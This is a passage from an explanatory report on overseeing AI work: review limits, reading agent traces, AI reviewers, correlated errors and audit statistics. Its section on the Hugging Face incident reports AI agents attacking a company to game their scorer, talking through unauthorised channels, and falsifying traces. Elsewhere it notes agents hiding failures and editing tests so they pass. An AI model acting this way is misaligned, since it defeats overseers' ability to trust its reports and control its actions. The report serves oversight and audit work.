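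The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. The rate for ordinary pull requests was roughly 80%, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

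In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* here is the reviewers' available time, not the cost of a check. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some outputs or spend less time on each. The number of undetected errors is *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the prevalence of errors and *d* is the detection rate, so it can rise even if AI systems become more accurate. For example, if prevalence halves while volume triples, undetected errors rise by half at the same detection rate, and by more if hurried reviewers catch a smaller share.

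Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical and is about fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications and court filings. A company that controls how much its AI systems produce can also slow them down.

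### Supervising an agent while it works

Asking a person to approve each of an agent's steps uses this scarce time badly. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading the requests. But suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to consider. At a detection rate of 13.6%, people would review about 73,500 requests, which would take 102 hours, for each dangerous command they stopped. That would be worthwhile for a command that could destroy a company's records, but not for one that could delete an afternoon's work.

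Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

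Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve every action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this, but they don't show that experienced users step in at the right moments. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who interrupts a slow agent hasn't necessarily noticed an error. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more attentive, from the start.

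People are less involved in harder tasks. In data from other companies' use of Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls (an agent's requests to use a program or service) for very simple tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks. Claude classified each tool call separately, so it couldn't see whether a person reviewed the result later.

### What an agent's record contains

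When nobody watched each step of an agent's work, a reviewer can read the *trace*, the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages. Some parts of the trace are more trustworthy than others.

| Part of the trace | What it contains | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent proposed to do | The agent may do something else |
| Stated reasoning | Text the agent wrote before acting | It may leave out what actually drove the action |
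| Tool calls and results | The commands the agent issued and what came back | Entries may be missing or, in rare cases, falsified |
| Messages | Exchanges with people and other agents | Some may have gone through channels that nobody recorded |
| Final report | The agent's account of what it did | It may omit failures or misdescribe results |

A language model writes its reasoning and final report the same way it writes any other text, so neither is guaranteed to describe the computation that produced its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning didn't reflect what drove their behaviour and their reports concealed failures. Agents can also misrepresent what a tool returned. Yet in another study Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed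 its tests.

Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a fault and that all the tests passed. The reviewer should find the tool call that ran the tests and read the result directly. The reviewer can also look for earlier steps in which the agent changed or deleted a test, since a test that no longer checks anything will pass. Running the original tests on the finished code provides a check that doesn't depend on the agent's record.

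A long trace may contain thousands of steps, so it makes sense to start with those that could do the most harm, such as deleting data, sending messages or spending money. This can make the review much shorter, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. The steps that follow a failure are also worth checking, because an agent that can't complete a task as instructed may try something that nobody authorised.

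### Reading the records after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and how difficult it was to find.

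OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. The records showed that about 1,200 had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. A reviewer could not have learned any of this from an agent's submitted answer.

The records also contained evidence of motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion relies partly on the agents' stated reasoning, but the researchers could compare it with thousands of messages and actions.

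The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their traces, and some researched how to falsify or delete them. METR estimates that about 7% of the traces it examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications it found were all small experiments that were easy to spot. The researchers found no sign of more ambitious tampering, though they might have missed tampering that succeeded. A trace is therefore weaker evidence when the agent has a reason and the means to alter it.

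To find out how complete the records were, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages and searched the traces for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. However, most traces had small gaps, so the collection captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A reviewer can do the same on a smaller scale by choosing a few known effects of an agent's work, such as changed files or sent emails, and searching the trace for the action that produced each one.

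The investigation also shows that people can be slow to understand what is already on record. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July and were active on it for days. OpenAI collected its contents on 20 July. The METR and Redwood researchers first arrived on 29 July and published their report on 26 August, seven weeks after the first message. OpenAI staff told the researchers that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

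Even with the records, the researchers at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, meant a stage of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, in mid-August. Their early work also relied on about 285 traces that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After pointing out that the first set was incomplete, they received a much broader set of 1,196 on the third visit.

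There was far too much material for three people to read. The researchers had about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was two million, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65 working years. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents and checked what they could. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. METR expects other errors remain. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

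## Using AI systems to review AI work

The AI agents that analysed the Hugging Face traces made mistakes. Organisations have the same problem when they use an *AI reviewer*, an AI system that looks for errors in another system's output. The reviewer can read everything at little cost, but it misses some errors and reports some that don't exist.

### Building and scoring an AI reviewer

The simplest AI reviewer is an ordinary language model instructed to list the faults in a text. The faults it can find depend on the material it receives. If it receives only the summary of a contract, it can detect that two prices in the summary disagree, but not that both differ from the contract. If it also receives the contract, it can check the summary against it, and with a tool for running code, it can calculate a total instead of estimating it.

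Developers can score an AI reviewer as an organisation would score a human one, by planting errors in some sound outputs. This gives them the detection rate *d* and, from the outputs they left alone, the false alarm rate *f*, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Users tend to care more about *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that really contain an error. With prevalence *p*, precision is

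*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

An AI reviewer's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually bad, can be far higher on a test than in use if bad outputs are rarer in use. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of sound ones. On a test where half the outputs contain a planted error, its precision is 90%. In use, if 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad, it flags 18 bad outputs and 98 sound ones, so its precision is about 16%. If the developer adjusts it to flag only 60% of bad outputs and 1% of sound ones, precision rises to about 55%, but the reviewer misses 8 bad outputs instead of 2.

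OpenAI did much of the early work on training models to review AI work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to critique summaries by imitating human-written critiques. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out.

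*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. People then rated critiques of the code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those ratings. Training on ratings can teach a model to write critiques that only sound right. The planted bugs offered some protection against this because the raters knew what a good critique had to mention. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' in 63% of cases.

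CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. McAleese and colleagues had it write many critiques of the same code and picked one by a score that included a bonus for each problem listed. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones, as happens when a human reviewer lowers the threshold for reporting a problem.

Companies now sell AI code reviewers, but the figures they publish don't quite measure precision, the share of findings that are correct. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a reviewer designed to raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses some bugs, and reports that the company's own programmers changed their code after about half of its comments. This fraction can differ from precision because programmers may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or make a harmless change because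 of a wrong one. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure leaves out any wrong findings that engineers skipped without marking.

Experts have more directly checked the errors flagged by AI systems that review scientific papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers and asked experts about 316 of the mistakes it reported. The experts confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The blogger lennxa reports in *ai checks papers for errors* that the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find errors in papers, put its own rate of wrong flags at around 10%. Neither figure includes the errors the tools missed, and an auditor estimating how common errors are has to correct for those as well as for false alarms.

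### Planted errors in medical papers

The largest reported advantage of AI reviewers over people is in finding errors in clinical trial papers. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California posted the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, the best of 15 language models found 96% of the errors that researchers had planted in three medical papers, while human reviewers of the same papers had found 27%.

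The human figure comes from a 2008 study for which the medical journal *BMJ* recruited 607 reviewers. The experimenters altered three reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive a treatment. *Keep calm and carry on* explains that each report contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each. The average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the report. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. The averages are slightly above 27%, perhaps because the preprint counts the minor errors too.

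Rust's team had not trained any of the 15 models to review medical papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, and even the weakest model found more than half of the errors. Because the models might have seen the old papers and discussions of them in training, the team also planted the same kinds of error in 58 trials from 2026, most published after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the originals. The best score on the 2026 trials was 99%, and models with freely available weights found 66% to 89% of the errors. Reviews took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes on average, depending on the model.

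Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison with people was somewhat unfair, though, because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who finds that the researchers assigned patients to treatments improperly has enough reason to reject the paper and may well stop there, whereas a language model told to find faults keeps going. A fair test would give people the same instruction and pay them for the time it takes.

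The models can also draw on standards that many reviewers in 2008 did not know. CONSORT, the main set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, was revised in 2010 and 2025. Some of what the models flagged as an error might have seemed acceptable to a competent reviewer in 2008.

Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that two other AI systems, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews by comparing each one with a fixed list of the planted errors, without knowing who had written it. A fixed list leaves little room for subjective judgement, but both judges come from Anthropic, as does the winning model. Having people score a sample of the reviews would help to rule out favouritism.

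None of these objections would explain the gap between 96% and 27%, and the models are probably much better at finding this kind of error than a typical unpaid reviewer. Their false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use them. The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of papers without planted errors. In the example of 1,000 reports with 20 bad ones, a reviewer that caught 96% of errors and had this false alarm rate would flag about 19 bad reports and 137 to 284 sound ones, for a precision of 6% to 12%.

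Some of those alarms may be justified. The models also criticised the original versions of papers from leading journals such as *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most often because the conclusions went further than the results. Published papers do overstate their results, so an unaltered paper isn't necessarily sound. Experts would have to examine each complaint to learn the actual rate of false alarms.

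A year earlier, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The models it tested recognised the items that a trial report covered well, but couldn't reliably detect missing information or flawed methods. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, since Rust's team planted specific errors, while the earlier study used faults already in the reports, which may be harder to find.

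Clinical trials also suit AI review unusually well, because they follow strict procedures and departures from them are easy to define. So a company can't infer from a 96% detection rate on trial reports how well the same model would review a marketing plan.

### How much an AI reviewer checks

An AI reviewer can miss an error that it would have found if it had checked. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured how much a reviewer checked by counting the figures it looked up before passing a draft.

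Lijo first works out how much checking is worthwhile. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose that *κ* is 5 minutes, that repairing an error costs 10 minutes, and that an error nobody catches costs 600 minutes later on. Another minute of checking is then worth its cost as long as the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. When prevalence *p* is higher than that, the best time to spend is

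*V* = *κ* ln(*p* / 0.0085).

This gives about 12 minutes at a prevalence of 10% and less than one minute at 1%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when checking ends. A better drafting model therefore saves the reviewer time, but it makes the finished work more accurate only if its error rate falls below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worth the time.

The result assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. If the true rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the work takes about 12 minutes less per draft, but ten times as many errors get through. Once those errors are accounted for, the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who instead believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes.

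Lijo tested parts of this on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies, from reports filed after its training data was collected. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5% (27/600) of briefs were wrong.

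When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer made more lookups on average at higher rates, as the model predicts, but no individual review followed the formula. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, it always checked everything.

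Lijo then told the reviewer in its instructions that the error rate was 3% for 40 briefs where it was actually 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it had the true rate, and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none with the true rate. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes per brief through missed errors.

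The reviewer missed errors only when it had not looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure, so it was no worse at recognising errors. A further instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection, but warning the reviewer about it did not. As with other agents, the record of what an AI reviewer looked at is better evidence than its own account.

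AI review can also be wasteful. When Lijo had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write briefs without planted errors, it made no mistakes in 140 of them. The reviewer, which had no information about this record, checked every line of 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write the briefs and the reviewer check them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

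The study is small and tests a single reviewer model on one kind of task. The instructions spelled out the costs, so the all-or-nothing pattern might partly reflect the model calculating from them. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run but didn't register them with an outside body. He also used another Claude model extensively to run the experiment and write the paper. The finding about false information is the firmest, since the same drafts produced very different amounts of checking.

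### Errors that two reviewers share

A second AI reviewer, like a second signature, helps less when it shares the first one's blind spots. The two then make *correlated errors*, meaning errors on the same cases more often than chance would give. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of errors and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of the errors (0.3² = 0.09). If their misses correlate at 0.5, both will miss 19.5% (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195). The table applies this calculation to the 20 serious errors among 1,000 reports, pairing a first reviewer that misses 30% with several possible second reviewers.

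| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Missed by both | Left from 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 6 |
| Equally good and independent | 30% | 0 | 9% | 1.8 |
| Equally good, with shared blind spots | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 |
| Weaker but independent | 50% | 0 | 15% | 3 |
| Always gives the same verdict | 30% | 1 | 30% | 6 |

The weaker, independent reviewer leaves fewer errors than the better one that shares the first reviewer's blind spots, so someone choosing a second reviewer by test score would pick the wrong one. An independent reviewer that caught only 35% of errors would be as useful as one that caught 70% but whose results had a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's.

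More reviewers of the same kind may not solve the problem either. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because all the reviewers respond identically to half of the errors and independently to the rest. They would then all miss the same 30% of the first half, so at least 15% of all errors would get past them, no matter how many reviewers there were.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared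 neither.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They adjusted for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree because both are right. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own.

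Shared errors matter even with only one AI reviewer, if it checks work from a similar model. The reviewer might answer each question itself and approve the output if the two answers agree. If it also gets half of the questions the writer missed wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the writer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the writer's errors. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, it would approve about 17%.

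Both studies used short test questions and models that are now old, so neither measures the correlation between two reviewers of a long report in 2026. More recent work mostly argues that the problem will persist. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' research to contain more correlated errors than people's, because the agents share weights, training processes and data. They are particularly concerned about safety assessments that combine many AI-written results, since someone who treats correlated results as independent will be far too confident, even if each result is sound.

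*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared 134 paid human reviews of academic papers with Claude Opus's reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors, who judged ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. AI judges have been found to favour similar models, which could explain the gap, but with only ten pairs it could also be chance. The editors also clearly preferred the AI reviews, so favouritism can't explain the whole result. However, the judges rated the quality of the reviews and didn't count errors, so a fluent review that overlooked a serious flaw could still have won.

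A second AI reviewer is more likely to be independent if it receives different evidence. Two models that both read a program may misunderstand it in the same way, but if one of them runs the program on new inputs, the result doesn't depend on how either model reads the code. In Lijo's experiment, the different evidence was a figure in the accounts. The reviewer and writer were both Claude models, but the reviewer caught the error every time it looked up that figure.

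### What people add, and whether they defer

A human reviewer is useful even if the AI reviewer is more accurate, because people and language models learn in very different ways and so may miss different errors. By the calculation above, a person who catches only 40% of errors, but independently of the AI, would reduce the share that gets through from 30% to 18%. The studies in earlier sections that compare human and AI mistakes suggest that a model's errors overlap less with a person's than with another model's, though few of those studies involved reviewing.

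People also have to decide which of the problems an AI reports are real. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist. In the Black Spatula Project, the main bottleneck is finding experts to confirm the suspected errors. AI review still takes human time, but it can help people decide where to spend it. In the example with 96% detection, a person would read between 156 and 303 flagged reports instead of all 1,000, and those would contain about 19 of the 20 bad ones. Most of the flagged reports would still be sound, so the person might get used to dismissing flags.

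AI review sometimes helps by revealing a disagreement that takes further research to settle. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, built an AI model that kept predicting boiling points that differed from a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original publications, he found that the error was in the database. The article also describes AI agents that tried to reproduce the claims of 92 conference papers and reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of them. Unless a person investigates, it is hard to know how many of those failures were due to errors in the papers rather than mistakes by the agents.

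People add nothing to an AI reviewer's work if they always accept its verdict. Their verdicts then have a correlation of 1 with the AI's, and the pair misses 30% of errors, just as the AI does alone. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes an experiment that gives some reason for concern. When AI advice steered 225 physicians towards a harmful choice, they made that choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians noticed that someone had manipulated the advice. The advice was about treating patients, and its designers meant it to mislead, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to an honest AI reviewer that overlooks a mistake.

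In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether AI-written statements were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The help improved their accuracy overall, but they relied on it too much when they saw the fact-checker's verdict, confidence and explanation. They relied on it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a person's elsewhere gave better results than using either for everything.

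Having an AI reviewer show evidence instead of a verdict works best for the errors it flags, because a person can examine the flagged passage. An output that the AI passes without comment comes with no such evidence, and may seem safer than it is. To find what the AI missed, someone has to review a few of those outputs from scratch, preferably without knowing that the AI passed them.

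## What a random sample of outputs can and cannot show

If an auditor picks outputs at random and checks each one from scratch, the share with errors is an estimate of how often the system fails across all the outputs. The auditor can also calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be.

Suppose a newspaper checks 500 randomly chosen AI summaries and finds errors in 10. The estimated error rate *r* is 10/500, or 2%. With *n* outputs in the sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

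*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*),

which gives 0.8% to 3.2%. If the newspaper repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The approximation is poor when errors are few, and an exact calculation gives 1.0% to 3.6%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many summaries. The total number of summaries hardly matters, so 500 out of a million are nearly as informative as 500 out of 10,000.

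An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 outputs, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. After such an audit, a company that issues 100,000 reports a year could still be issuing nearly 1,000 bad ones. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 outputs without an error.

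The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, so 300 summaries written in one afternoon about the same football match contain less information than 300 written over the whole year. One answer to each of 300 questions also reveals little about any particular question. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that questions with no failures so far can differ in how likely they are to produce one later.

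*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

### Checking risky outputs more often

With a simple random sample, the auditor spends most of their time on outputs that are probably fine. *Stratified sampling* divides the outputs into groups and samples each group separately, so the auditor can check more outputs from the risky groups. The auditor then has to reweight the results, because the sample no longer has the same mix as the whole.

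Suppose a company has 10,000 AI-written reports, of which 1,000 are of a kind that often goes wrong. An auditor checks 200 of these and 200 of the other 9,000, and finds 30 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw error rate is 31/400, or 7.8%, which is far too high for the company as a whole. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all reports gives

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.95%.

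The same method works when every output has its own chance of selection, for example because a risk score determines it. If output *i* had a chance *πᵢ* of selection, and *yᵢ* is 1 when it contains an error and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated rate among *N* outputs is

(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the outputs in the sample. In the example, each risky report had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so each error there counts as 5. Each of the other reports had a 1 in 45 chance, so the single error there counts as 45. The total is 30 × 5 + 45 = 195 errors in 10,000 reports, or 1.95% again.

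A simple random sample would need about 720 reports to be as precise as these 400. But one report now has a large effect on the estimate. If the auditor had missed the error in the second group, the estimate would have been 1.5%. Reports that have no chance of selection are a bigger problem, because weighting cannot correct for leaving them out.

### Correcting for mistakes by the auditor

These calculations treat the auditor's verdicts as correct. Real auditors miss errors and raise false alarms, but we can correct for both if we know how often they happen. *Sensitivity* is another name for the detection rate, and *specificity* is the share of sound outputs that the auditor correctly passes. With a true error rate *θ*, the share of outputs that the auditor flags is

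flagged rate = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

The first part comes from real errors and the second from false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 4% of outputs. The true error rate is then 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5.1%. In 1,000 outputs, that means about 51 errors. The auditor catches about 30 of them and wrongly flags between 9 and 10 sound outputs, for a total of 40 flags.

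The flagged rate can also be too high. With the same auditor, this happens whenever the true error rate is below about 2.4%, because false alarms then outnumber missed errors. Even a system that never made a mistake would appear to have an error rate of 1%.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, based on a *calibration set* of outputs for which people have established the ground truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore include the uncertainty from this set in their confidence intervals. When errors are rare, specificity matters most. Suppose the specificity of 0.99 came from an auditor who wrongly flagged 2 of 200 sound outputs. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.964 to 0.999, and the corrected error rate from 0.7% to 6.5%.

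*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the auditor can barely tell good outputs from bad ones. An auditor who flags half of the bad outputs and half of the good ones has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so the formula divides by zero.

People often calibrate an AI auditor on a small set and then apply it to a much larger one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study then used these figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same on the larger set.

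The formula must change when one document can contain many errors, because nobody can count the mistakes a document doesn't contain. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker found 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 papers. They also planted 90 mistakes to measure its detection rate, and it found 60% of them. At that rate, the papers would contain 263 / 0.6 ≈ 438 mistakes, or about seven per paper, and more if real mistakes are harder to find than planted ones.

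### Combining many AI judgements with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses an AI to judge two sets of outputs, one large and one small, and humans to judge only the small one. Comparing the AI's judgements with the humans' on the small set shows how far off the AI's estimate of the error rate is.

Suppose an AI reviewer flags 4.5% of 10,000 outputs. People check another 400 random outputs and find errors in 20 of them (5%), while the AI flags 16 (4%). The AI's rate was one percentage point too low in the small set, so the combined estimate is

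4.5% + (5% − 4%) = 5.5%.

The estimate is right on average even if the AI is biased, because the human checks measure the bias. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), applied the method to several real datasets. In every one, treating the AI's predictions as the truth gave a confidence interval that missed the correct value. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the method's formula for an average to survey statisticians in 1976.

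How much human work the AI saves depends on how often it agrees with people. If 12 of the AI's 16 flags in the small set were real errors, the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 600 human checks alone. If the AI caught the same 12 errors but also flagged 19 sound outputs, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 270 human checks, and the auditor would do better to ignore the AI. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns of this problem. The usual remedy is to multiply both AI rates by a number *λ*, where 1 uses the AI fully and 0 ignores it. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable *λ* can ensure that the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human checks alone.

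For prediction-powered estimates, the outputs that humans check have to be a random sample of the same kind of output that the AI judges. Lee and colleagues show that these estimates can become biased when the two sets differ. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when, for example, the human-checked set deliberately contains many more bad outputs, as long as the AI's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. But it is usually less precise, so the better choice depends on which assumption is safer.

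### Estimating what nobody has found yet

An auditor may know the error rate well and still not know whether the next failure will be of a familiar type. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for such problems, which came out of his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, according to *Besting Good--Turing* (2025). The method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once.

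If an auditor has recorded 400 failures of an AI system, and 20 types of failure appear only once among them, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 20/400, or 5%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded failure as if it were the next one. For 20 of the 400, the other 399 include no failure of the same type.

The 5% is a share of failures, so if 2% of outputs fail, about 1 in 1,000 outputs should contain a new type of failure. The estimate doesn't show whether the unseen failures are of one type or a hundred, or how much harm they would do. It also depends on how the auditor sorts failures. An auditor who put all 20 rare failures in an "other" category would get an estimate of zero, although the system would be no safer.

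Developers often want to keep testing until such an estimate is low enough. But the estimate fluctuates by chance and will sometimes dip below the target too early, so a developer who stops at the first dip will be overconfident. To address this, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that a developer can check after every test. With 95% probability, the true chance of a new failure stays at or below this limit throughout testing.

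The method treats testing as a bet that new types of failure are rare. In a simplified version, a gambler's money grows by 10% after each test without a new type of failure, and falls to a tenth after each test with one. If at least 10% of tests would produce a new type, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. A gambler who reaches it therefore has good evidence that the chance is now below 10%. Reaching it takes 32 tests in a row without a new type, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that a burst of discoveries early in testing doesn't wipe out the gambler's money.

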